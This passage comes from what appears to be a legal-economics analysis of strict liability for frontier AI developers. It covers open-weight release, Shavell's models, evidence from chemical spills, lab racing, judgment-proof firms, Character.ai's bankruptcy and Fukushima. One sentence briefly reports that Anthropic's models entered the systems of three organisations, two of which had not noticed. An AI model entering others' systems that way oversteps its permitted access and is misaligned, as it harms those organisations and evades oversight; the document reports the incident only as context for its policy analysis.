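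- If the two companies split the damages equally, the developer saves only $3 million by spending $4 million, so it skips the tests. The hospital group saves $1.5 million by spending $1 million, so it pays for the nurses. Precautions and remaining harm together cost $10 million a year.
- If the developer owes everything, it runs the tests, but the hospital group has no financial reason to pay for the nurses. The total is again $10 million.
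- If the developer is strictly liable but can recover half the damages from a careless hospital group, the hospital group pays for the nurses to avoid that bill. The developer bears all the remaining harm, so it runs the tests. The total falls to $8 million.

The best rule in this example combines strict liability for the developer with negligence for the deployer. The ARCH Act formally includes both parts, because it preserves negligence claims against deployers. But families who can collect everything from the developer without proving fault have little reason to sue the hospital group too. The hospital group's risk of having to pay then depends on whether the developer has a right to contribution from it, which the bill leaves unclear.

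The institute should add an express right of contribution from negligent deployers. Victims could still collect the full amount from the developer. Some developers would probably use this right to bring small customers into expensive lawsuits, so it might need to be limited to large deployers or to serious carelessness.

### Whether open-weight release survives

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. It cannot monitor the copies, close a suspicious user's account or withdraw the model. The five years of liability under section 5(d) of the ARCH Act would still apply to the copies and to models that other people derived from the release.

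Supporters of open models think this puts the blame in the wrong place. During the 2024 dispute over a California AI safety bill, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that developers cannot predict every use of their models. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued for regulating the uses. The White House took a similar position because it generally prefers light regulation. Latham & Watkins report that the White House's March 2026 framework, which does not bind Congress, recommends that states should not penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress enacted that recommendation, it would defeat much of the purpose of section 5(d) and also protect developers of closed models.

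Those who want developers to pay reply that the developer gave up control voluntarily. In a statement to US senators, Mackenzie Arnold recommended that Congress consider either strict liability for malicious use of open-sourced or stolen weights, or a duty to keep weights secure. Arnold would hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from weapons of mass destruction.

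Ng's comparison of AI models to motors works for a model that adds little to what a criminal could already do. It fails for a model that supplies the expertise someone lacks to build a biological weapon, because a lack of motors is not what stops people from building guided bombs. But a developer may not know which kind of model it has until long after release.

A developer that is liable for catastrophes might still publish a model's weights if the risk is low enough. Suppose a catastrophe would cost it $50 billion in damages, and the released model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year. The expected liability over five years is $25 million, which a large company might accept to attract engineers and customers. At 1 in 500 a year, the expected liability is $500 million, and the company would probably keep the weights private or publish a weaker model.

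Open-model advocates have a good answer to this calculation. Developers of open models are probably the least likely to be able to charge for the benefits they create, because researchers and small companies use the weights for free. If a release were worth $2 billion to the public and $100 million to the developer, an expected liability of $500 million would deter the developer from releasing the model, even though the release would do more good than harm.

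The ARCH Act would not cover most open models, since few of them require enough computing to qualify or could cause a catastrophe. It also exempts websites that host other people's models, such as Hugging Face. The institute's product liability bill, however, treats hosting as a form of distribution. A site that hosted a defective frontier model could be jointly liable even for a single injury, if hosting it was a proximate cause. For open models in general, this liability for hosts may be a bigger threat than five years of liability for catastrophes.

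Damages are hardest to collect from a foreign developer. If an American hospital downloads a free Chinese model and patients die as a result, the ARCH Act makes the developer liable and exempts the hospital, but the developer may have no assets in the United States. This would give free foreign models an advantage over American ones, whose developers would have to account for expected damages. Appointing an American agent would allow a lawsuit to begin but wouldn't provide money to pay the damages.

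Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, the hospital could be liable in place of the absent developer. This rule is harsh on a hospital whose American supplier goes bankrupt, but much more reasonable here, because the hospital could have chosen a model whose developer an American court can reach. A state that adopted the ARCH Act could copy the rule for foreign developers and leave out the part about insolvency.

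## How liability without fault changes what a developer does

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money preventing them. Economists use a simple model to predict how much it will spend under strict liability and under negligence. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) used this model to show that the two rules differ less in how carefully companies act than in how much dangerous activity they undertake.

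### How much care a company takes

Suppose a company spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, though each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. An accident causes harm *h*. The total cost to society is the spending plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

The best level of care, *x*\*, minimizes this total. Beyond it, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

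Under strict liability, the company pays *h* whenever there is an accident, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses *x*\*. Under negligence, if the court requires exactly *x*\*, a company that spends that much owes nothing for accidents. Spending less would make it liable for them and bring its expected cost to at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, so the company again chooses *x*\*.

For example, a developer might spend $500 million a year on precautions that cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $2 billion to $1 billion a year, so the precautions save twice what they cost.

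| Yearly cost to the developer | Without the precautions | With the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0.5bn |
| Negligence, if the court would require the precautions | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| Strict liability | $2bn | $1.5bn |

A developer with no liability skips the precautions, but it would take them under either negligence or strict liability. This assumes that it could pay $100 billion in damages, which few companies could. Even with the precautions, there is a 1% chance of an accident each year, and the victims would be compensated under strict liability but not under negligence.

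### How much of the activity it undertakes

Suppose the developer's model earns $1.2 billion a year before these costs. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, keeps $700 million and continues to offer the model. Under strict liability, it would lose $300 million a year, so it shuts the model down or finds a less dangerous way to offer it. If $1.2 billion is the model's full value to people, shutting it down is the right decision, because the model costs society $1.5 billion a year.

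In the general version, a company chooses how often to carry on an activity, and each occasion costs *x*\* in reasonable care and *p*(*x*\*)*h* in expected harm. Under strict liability, the company stops when one more occasion is worth less than the sum of these costs. Under negligence, it counts only *x*\*, so it carries on the activity too often. The excess grows with the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, which could be very large for a catastrophic risk.

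Prices can have the same effect. In one of Shavell's examples, strictly liable taxi drivers raise their fares to cover the harm they cause to pedestrians, so people take fewer taxis. If the AI model had 50 million subscribers, paying for the $1 billion of remaining harm would add $20 a year to each subscription, and a safer competitor could charge less.

Contracts between AI companies can complicate the effect of liability on safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells other firms access to its AI, and finds that making the provider liable can directly raise investment in safety but indirectly lower it. In one case, investment doesn't change and only the provider's fees rise.

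People who expect full compensation for any harm have less reason to limit their own use of AI agents. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm leads both developers and potential victims to choose the right level of activity, so lawmakers have to decide whose activity matters more. For an engineered pathogen, the developer's activity clearly matters more, because the people who catch the disease can do little to prevent it.

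### Precautions that negligence may miss

Strict liability and negligence produce the same care only if courts can tell what the best precautions are and whether the company took them. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that a court needs to measure only the harm under strict liability, while under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and observe the actual level.

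Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law would require developers only to adopt well-established safety practices. Suppose $100 million of the $500 million in the example pays for standard tests, which cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.9%, and the other $400 million pays for research into new ways of controlling models, which cuts it further to 1%. A court would probably find a developer negligent for skipping the tests, but not for failing to invent something. The developer would then have no financial reason to do the research, even though it would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year.

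Even strict liability would probably produce too little safety research. A method that one developer discovers could make its competitors' models safer too, but the developer saves only on the damages it would have had to pay itself. Weil accepts this and suggests prizes and public funding for such research.

Delaying a release is another precaution that a court is unlikely to require. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, published by Filan, Weil says that a developer that sees a one in a million chance of human extinction should wait six months if better tools for inspecting models might arrive. A jury could hardly call a company careless for releasing a model in March that had passed every known test, just because a new test appeared in September. A strictly liable developer would have to compare six months of lost sales with the damages it might avoid by waiting.

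Some precautions leave no evidence. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. At an AI company, an equivalent might be how attentively an engineer reads an agent's logs at the end of a long shift. Managers can encourage attention by hiring more people and rewarding those who report problems, and strict liability makes this worthwhile even if no outsider could check how attentively the engineers work.

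Instead of imposing liability without fault, a legislature could set a demanding standard of care, such as requiring developers to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety research. That would help ensure they spend enough, but they could meet the standard with cheap, publishable research that does not improve safety.

### Evidence from hazardous-waste laws

Nobody can yet measure how strict liability affects AI accidents. The closest evidence comes from chemical spills in the United States. The 1980 federal Superfund law made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst hazardous-waste sites. States passed similar laws for other sites, but some required proof of negligence. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty had it by 1995, so economists could compare states with each other and over time.

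*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) counted reported spills of several kinds of chemical. For halogenated solvents, the liability rule did not help explain the number of spills once the amount and type of manufacturing were taken into account. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate number of spills in states with strict liability.

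Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied injuries from spills at plants in the 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1987 and 1995. In their initial estimate, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states with negligence liability. When they controlled for lasting differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40%.

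The likely explanation is that states adopted strict liability because they had a problem with spills. Past spills and injuries strongly predicted which states would adopt it. The economists therefore estimated each state's probability of having strict liability from its past spills, industry, education and politics, and used that probability in place of the actual law. This reversed the result, so that a state with strict liability had about half as many injuries as a comparable state without it.

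The estimated effect ranges from doubling injuries to halving them, depending on the method, so it deserves some caution. The last method also assumes that the factors used to predict a state's law affect injuries only through that law, which is doubtful for past injuries. In a separate comparison among states that already had strict liability, injuries fell by only about 10% every five years. Austin and Alberini (2001) repeated that strict liability appeared to reduce spills only when the analysis accounted for why states adopted it. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), concluded that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases.

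The effect also depended on the size of the firm. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In states with negligence liability, a 1% increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. Alberini and Austin suspect that large companies handed risky work to small ones that could not pay damages. They cite Allied Chemical, which in 1973 subcontracted the production of a pesticide to a firm run by two former employees. That firm was worth $32 when regulators later fined it $3.8 million.

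There is also a little evidence on how liability affects the level of activity. Alberini and Austin cite a 1984 study of oil companies that were strictly liable by law for spills. It found that the companies' bids for offshore tracts reflected the environmental risks of drilling there. This suggests that companies consider liability before they start a project.

The studies make it plausible that strict liability reduces accidents among companies that can pay damages. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The average state had 13 spill injuries a year, so a chemical company could see the consequences of carelessness, whereas an AI developer would have to respond to the risk of a kind of accident that has never happened.

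### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Critics usually object that strict liability discourages innovation. Suppose the model in the example, which earns $1.2 billion and costs $1.5 billion, also brings the public $2 billion of benefit that the developer cannot charge for. The developer would shut the model down under strict liability, even though it should stay in operation, but would keep it running under negligence.

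Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of excusing the harm. A subsidy of a little over $300 million a year would keep the model running. Excusing the harm is also a subsidy, but it is poorly targeted, because it is worth $1 billion a year to this developer and would be worth $5 billion to a competitor whose model was equally useful but five times as dangerous.

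But somebody has to pay the right subsidy. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI development, but there's no reason to expect that money to go to the models that liability would otherwise shut down. His reply works better when liability leads a developer to take precautions than when it leads the developer to shut a model down. If a developer can make its model much safer for $500 million and still earn a profit, liability will mostly make the model safer, and the public will keep its benefits.

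### Wrong awards and late awards

Juries may get the damages wrong, but Weil tells Filan that this matters less than it seems, as long as they don't consistently award too much or too little. If juries awarded $50 billion half the time and $150 billion the other half for a $100 billion harm, the developer would still expect to pay $100 billion on average and would take the same precautions.

A consistent error is more serious. If juries always awarded half the true harm, the precautions would save the developer only $500 million, exactly what they cost. Awards for deaths may be consistently too low. Weil says that American tort awards tend to be lower than the roughly $10 million per life that regulators use, largely because they exclude the value of the life to the person who died.

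Negligence works better than strict liability when awards are low. In Shavell's model, a careless developer pays for every accident under negligence and a careful one pays for none, so the precautions in the example remain worthwhile until awards fall below $25 billion, compared with $50 billion under strict liability. This advantage applies only to precautions that a court would recognise.

Developers also pay damages long after the accident. If victims collect eight years later and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100 billion award is equivalent to paying about $47 billion on the day of the accident. The precautions then save the developer about $470 million, less than they cost, so it skips them. Courts can correct this by adding interest from the date of the accident, if the rate is high enough.

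Critics of relying on tort law also worry that judges will take too long to settle the rules. Weil answers that companies respond to the liability they expect, and that a statute can tell them what to expect before anyone sues. This is convincing if the statute is clear, but it doesn't help when a developer underestimates the danger. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion in harm, and precautions costing $500 million would halve its probability. A developer that wrongly puts that probability at 0.2% expects the precautions to save only $100 million, so it will not take them. Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, which would have a more cautious insurer assess the risk too.

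### Rivals that race

A developer might refuse to delay a release even if it accepts that it should, because a competitor would get ahead. Suppose that waiting six months would cut its expected damages by $600 million and cost it $200 million in sales. A strictly liable developer would wait. It would still wait if it also lost a market lead worth $300 million, but not if the lead were worth $1 billion. Making the competitor liable too does not change this calculation, because each company would still gain by going first.

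In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two problems: racing laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative model, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, this would take 69 months.

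The share of the extra danger that comes from competition for the prize depends on the assumptions. In Gan's model, this share averages 65% if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance. Liability could reduce the rest of the extra danger, but would leave the prize in place. These percentages should not be taken as estimates, because Gan assumes how fast the laboratories race and then sets their sensitivity to the prize to produce that speed. The model also counts only the laboratories' own losses from a catastrophe, so liability for harm to everyone else would slow them more than it does in the model.

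Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint. They model two firms that both lose all future profits in a disaster. If the risk is low, the firms race, but if it is high enough, each has a selfish reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh add that holding back would be easier if the firms bore any of society's losses, as liability would require. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their progress, because one can then build a lead before its rival responds.

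Experimental evidence also suggests that pressure from rivals can make development less safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' unsafe choices to their position in the race, but this finding was exploratory and the experiment did not test liability.

The best reply to this objection is that strict liability, unlike a voluntary pledge, binds every developer a court can reach. Gan finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. But an American court may not be able to reach a Chinese developer. Weil says that a treaty requiring the United States and China to enforce each other's tort judgments would help a great deal, but may not be feasible. For now, the race seriously limits liability's effect on when developers release their systems. It has less influence on whether liability leads them to take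 precautions that cost money but little time.

### Incidents that companies hide

Strict liability gives even a careful company a reason to hide an accident. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. If disclosure had meant automatic liability, a less open company might have kept quiet.

Suppose an incident caused $300 million of harm, and outsiders have a 40% chance of discovering who was responsible if the developer says nothing. Disclosure would cost the developer $300 million, while silence would cost it $120 million on average. A law could make silence more expensive than disclosure by requiring developers to report incidents and adding a penalty for concealment. In this case the penalty would have to be more than $450 million, and few reporting laws have penalties that large.

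Negligence liability also encourages secrecy, because a company's internal warnings are the best evidence against it. An engineer who writes "this test is not safe" helps a future claimant prove carelessness, so lawyers may advise staff not to write such things down. Under strict liability the company owes compensation whether or not it was careless, so the warning does less harm in court. Strict liability may therefore lead to better internal records, though also to fewer public reports. Concealment matters less for the largest harms, since a company can't hide a blackout, although it may be able to hide its part in causing one.

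Concealment could also affect the evidence on spills, because the data came from reports. Alberini and Austin included population density and membership of environmental groups in their analysis partly to allow for differences in reporting. They also counted injuries, which are presumably harder to hide than leaks.

### Liability compared with regulation

A regulator could order the developer to take the $500 million of precautions. It would not have to wait for an accident, and the developer could not escape the order by being too poor to pay damages. But the regulator would need to know which precautions were right for which companies. If it ordered a developer with a much safer model to spend the same $500 million to cut its yearly risk from 0.02% to 0.01%, expected harm would fall by only $10 million. Under strict liability, that developer would sensibly choose not to spend the money.

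The main argument in Weil and Arnold (2025), *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a set of comments on California's policy, is that liability adjusts to the size of the harm and lets developers choose their own precautions. It also postpones the hardest decisions until there are facts to judge. People who disagree about the danger can still agree to liability, because a developer whose model never hurts anyone pays no damages, whereas regulation costs money immediately even if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

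Weil was answering scholars who see tort law mainly as a stopgap until regulators act. Weil wants tort law to be central, but accepts that it leaves gaps besides harm to elections. A company may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, however much it would owe in damages. And if one developer's published model helps competitors catch up, and another developer cuts corners in response, no court would make the first developer pay for the result. Weil thinks these two problems may require direct regulation.

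Whether to use regulation or liability should depend on what people already know. If a precaution is cheap and clearly effective, such as isolating a dangerous test from the internet, a rule can require it today, so there is little point in waiting for a lawsuit. Liability is more useful for encouraging research that nobody has done yet and for influencing whether a developer releases a model at all.

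Liability and regulation can operate together, as long as obeying the regulator does not end the developer's liability. Weil and Arnold warn against exempting companies from liability in return for light requirements such as transparency and outside checks. Under an exemption like the one in Illinois's SB 3444, the developer in the example could publish a safety report, run its $100 million of standard tests and drop the $400 million of research.

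## Losses larger than the company can pay

A developer with $10 billion cannot pay $100 billion in damages, even if it is liable for the full amount. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Its victims receive only part of what they are owed, and the company has less reason to take care, because any harm beyond $10 billion adds nothing to what it will pay.

### The model with limited assets

Shavell added this limit to his earlier model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the company's assets are *a*, it no longer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. It minimises:

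*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *h* and *a*)

In the earlier example, precautions costing $500 million a year cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $1 billion a year. For a strictly liable developer with $10 billion of assets, the precautions would reduce expected damages only from $200 million to $100 million a year. The developer would be spending $500 million to save $100 million, so it would not take them. The precautions would pay for themselves only if the developer had at least $50 billion of assets, because 1% of that is $500 million.

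| Developer's assets | Yearly saving from the precautions under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence, if the court would require them |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $100m | $200m |
| $25bn | $250m | $500m |
| $50bn | $500m | $1bn |
| $100bn | $1bn | $2bn |

When losses exceed what the company can pay, negligence does better than strict liability, as it does when awards are too low, but only for precautions that a court would recognise. This is a problem for supporters of strict liability, because catastrophes are the accidents most likely to exceed a company's assets.

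Limited assets also affect which precautions a company prefers. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would cut the damage from an accident from $100 billion to $50 billion without making the accident less likely. A developer with $10 billion would lose everything either way, so the system is worth nothing to it.

The company may also run a model that it ought to shut down. The model in the example earns $1.2 billion a year. If the company has $10 billion of assets and takes no precautions, it expects to pay $200 million a year in damages and keep the other $1 billion, while the expected harm to other people is $2 billion a year.

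### What victims could collect from an AI company

The largest developers appear far too rich for unpayable losses to be a concern. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI planned to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Either figure is about thirty times the $50 billion at which the precautions pay for themselves.

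However, a company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect it to make, and victims cannot collect profits that a disaster has prevented. Investors had valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, before it disclosed some financial details. The $500 billion drop since then happened without an accident. An accident could cause a much larger drop, because customers might leave and a court or regulator might stop the company from running its main product.

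Anthropic's revenue and net loss are also poor measures of what victims could collect. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue goes to wages and computing bills. The loss came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that holders can convert into shares, rather than from cash spending. If a disaster struck before the bondholders converted, they would be creditors competing with the victims for the same money.

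A developer may also own few of the things it depends on. Anthropic uses cloud computing from Amazon and Google to train and run its models, and its creditors could not seize those companies' data centres. They could seize the model's weights, but few buyers would want a model that had just caused a catastrophe. Insurance would add little to what creditors could recover. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors about liabilities its insurance may not cover. One specialist policy for AI errors has a limit of $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times).

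In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders, who have a right to particular assets if the company doesn't repay them, are first in line for those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes come next. Accident victims are usually unsecured creditors, so they share what is left with suppliers and most bondholders.

Suppose a disaster causes $100 billion of harm and the developer's assets then sell for $30 billion. Secured lenders take $12 billion, and bankruptcy costs take $1 billion. The victims share the remaining $17 billion with other unsecured creditors, who are owed $20 billion. Each gets about 14 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive about $14 billion in total.

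The prospect of losing its market value still gives a company's shareholders a reason to prevent disasters. If a disaster wiped out a company worth $1.5 trillion, they would lose $1.5 trillion even if the victims got nothing. Cutting the yearly chance of that by one percentage point is worth $15 billion a year to them, so they should be willing to spend $500 million on precautions. Liability adds little to this incentive if customers would leave after a disaster even without it. If customers would stay, the business keeps its value and the victims may be able to take it over. In the 1980s, for example, a trust for asbestos victims received a large part of the shares in Johns-Manville, the bankrupt manufacturer of the asbestos.

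The largest companies are therefore judgment-proof only for very large losses, but such losses are easy to imagine. If a pathogen killed a million people and each death was valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the harm would be $10 trillion. Even the whole $1.5 trillion would cover only 15% of that.

### Character's bankruptcy

The bankruptcy of a much smaller AI company, Character Technologies, shows what happens to victims' claims. The company runs Character.ai, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and was the defendant in *Garcia*, the Florida case over a 14-year-old boy's suicide. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*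 reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy partly because of lawsuits, but it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly because of spending on computing and specialist staff. It hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it together, including state investigations and private suits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes suits by Kentucky, over self-harm by children, and Pennsylvania, over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

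In January 2026 Character and Google, which had licensed Character's technology and rehired its founders, agreed in principle to settle five families' cases. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German article that relies on Reuters, reports that the settlements were neither final nor paid when Character went bankrupt. A family with an unpaid settlement may therefore become one creditor among many. Google is not bankrupt, and the families' claims against it do not end automatically. This is a practical argument for joint liability, because a second defendant that can pay may matter more to a family than holding the first strictly liable.

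If the sale goes through as planned, whoever buys Character's business will not inherit the claims. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Creditors can then claim against the sale money, but not against the buyer. Such sales can help creditors, since nobody would pay much for a business with an unknown number of lawsuits attached. But they also let the buyer keep using the technology without taking on the liabilities that arose from it.

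Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character's technology. It insisted on completing the deal through the bankruptcy court because of Character's shrinking cash and legal risks, according to Mathur's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. Disney also hired 66 of Character's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times the price of the licence. Skilled staff may be an AI company's most valuable asset, but its creditors cannot sell them to recover what they are owed.

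Representatives of 41 states objected that the hiring had disadvantaged other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve releases that would have protected Disney and the former employees from legal claims, leaving those for a possible later ruling.

On 2 December Character announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. With Disney's licence, the sales would bring in $44.7 million, less than 5% of the 2023 valuation. If Character kept losing money at its earlier rate, two months in bankruptcy would use up more than a third of the proceeds. On 3 December the state attorneys general asked the judge to postpone the sale hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

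The families' settlement amounts are not public, so it is too early to say what proportion the families will lose. Their suits also concerned harm to individual users, not a catastrophe. If settlements with a few families can still be unpaid nine months later, thousands of victims of a single disaster could wait much longer.

### Keeping assets out of reach

Character had little money left, but a rich company can also keep its assets out of accident victims' reach. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki 1996) describes how companies do this by borrowing against their assets or dividing their business among several corporations. For example, a developer could set up a subsidiary to run its most dangerous tests. The subsidiary would rent its chips, license the model from its parent and keep only enough cash for next month's wages. If its AI agents caused $5 billion of damage, the victims would have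 a good claim against a company with almost no assets to pay it.

A parent company doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Courts make exceptions if, for instance, the parent used the subsidiary to commit fraud or ignored the separation between them. A parent that gave dangerous orders itself may also be liable for its own conduct. Victims would have to prove these facts even under strict liability.

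In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for evidence that companies respond to liability in this way. They compared growth in the number of small companies in American industries between 1967 and 1980 with how much each industry exposed its workers to substances that cause cancer. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%.

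This fits Alberini and Austin's suspicion that large chemical companies handed risky work to small ones. But other things changed in hazardous industries during those years, including safety regulation, which may have been less strict for small firms. The comparison also applies better to cancer than to most AI accidents. A worker may fall ill twenty years after exposure, when a small employer has already closed, whereas the victim of a cyberattack usually knows about the damage within weeks or months. Small companies also can't afford to train a frontier model, though they could fine-tune one or run agents for a client.

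Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, isolated the effect better by using a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v Bestfoods*. The Court held that a parent company is liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution only if the parent ran the polluting plant itself or a court has grounds to disregard the separation between the two companies. The ruling gave parents new protection in parts of the country where federal appeals courts had held them liable more readily, but changed little where those courts already applied a similar rule.

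Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parent companies gained protection. Their plants seemed to be investing less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, rather than producing more.

An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, and it concerns routine pollution, which a company can measure every year, so it can't be used as an estimate for AI catastrophes. But it is good evidence for the main prediction of Shavell's model, that a company takes less care when its parent no longer has to pay. An AI liability law that held only the subsidiary liable would weaken the incentive to take care in the same way.

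### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A 1961 law made the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable for the damage, with no limit on the amount. The law excused an operator if an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the accident, but the government did not think this exception applied, and TEPCO accepted liability.

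The law required TEPCO to have ¥120 billion of financial security for the Fukushima Daiichi plant, about $1.5 billion at the time. Private nuclear insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government provided this money under an indemnity agreement for which TEPCO had paid fees. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the security. In December 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, including cleaning up the land and dismantling the reactors.

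TEPCO's shares were worth more than ¥3 trillion just before the accident and lost over 90% of their value within three months. Holders of about ¥5 trillion of its bonds had a legal right to be paid before the victims. If TEPCO had gone bankrupt that summer, bondholders could have taken most of the money before evacuated families received anything. The government also needed someone to keep the reactors cool and supply electricity to Tokyo.

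The state kept TEPCO from going bankrupt. In 2011 parliament created a public body to give TEPCO money for compensation, using bonds the government issues to that body. TEPCO and other nuclear operators repay this money over decades through yearly contributions. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion of capital into TEPCO and took a majority of the voting rights. Victims received far more than they could have got from TEPCO's own assets, but Japan's taxpayers and electricity customers took on much of the cost and the risk of not being repaid.

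The rescue spared TEPCO's lenders, though its shareholders lost most of their money. The prospect of a government bailout limits what a company expects to lose, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard." If lenders to an AI developer expect a bailout to spare them too, they have little reason to ask how it tests its agents before they lend it $10 billion.

The evidence that a shortage of assets caused the accident is weaker for Fukushima. In 2008, calculations for TEPCO showed that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more study and did not build a new sea wall. Shareholders later sued former directors for failing to act.

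Suppose an effective wall would have cost ¥50 billion. TEPCO's shareholders would have gained from building it if it reduced the chance of losing a ¥3 trillion company by more than 1 in 60 over the plant's remaining life. Society, with ¥23.4 trillion at stake, would have gained if the reduction was more than about 1 in 470. Limited assets can explain the decision only if managers thought the reduction was between these two figures. The managers seem instead to have doubted the tsunami calculation. Unlimited liability could not have made them build a wall against a wave they did not expect, and a larger company might well have made the same mistake.

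### Three sizes of loss

The Fukushima nuclear disaster cost more than TEPCO owned, but others could still pay, since the victims were alive, the courts were open and the Japanese government could borrow. Losses this large are a serious problem for a liability system, but in principle an insurer, a parent company, other AI developers or the state can cover the shortfall. A developer may also take better precautions if someone with a reason to check on it has promised the money in advance.

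A loss of $10 trillion is more than the US government spends in a year, and would probably exceed what the whole AI industry could pay. Making rival developers cover the shortfall would not solve the problem, because the same disaster would frighten away their customers and investors. Nuclear operators can repay a loss over thirty years because people keep buying electricity, but a developer might have no product to sell after its model had killed a million people.

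Once a loss exceeds all the money that might be available to pay for it, a larger loss does not increase the damages paid. Suppose the industry could raise at most $2 trillion. A precaution that reduced the deaths in a disaster from a million to 500,000 would cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. The industry would owe more than it could raise in either case, so the precaution would not reduce the damages it paid.

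The largest losses would leave no court to award damages, or nobody to claim them, so even a developer with unlimited assets would pay nothing. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a lasting collapse of government would have much the same effect.

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion can afford only one of two safety projects. The first removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion, and the second removes a 0.1% chance of human extinction. Strict liability alone would favour the first, because it saves the developer $1 billion in expected damages while the second saves none. But with eight billion people alive, the second would prevent eight million expected deaths, or about $80 trillion in expected harm at $10 million a life.

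The developer's managers and shareholders would also die, which gives them a personal reason to choose the second project. But that reason is limited to protecting their own lives and those of people they care about. They would have it without any liability law, and requiring the developer to hold more money would not strengthen it.

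## Punitive damages for risks no court could ever compensate

The largest AI disasters could leave nobody able to collect damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts make its developer pay punitive damages for the risk that it could have caused such a disaster. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter.

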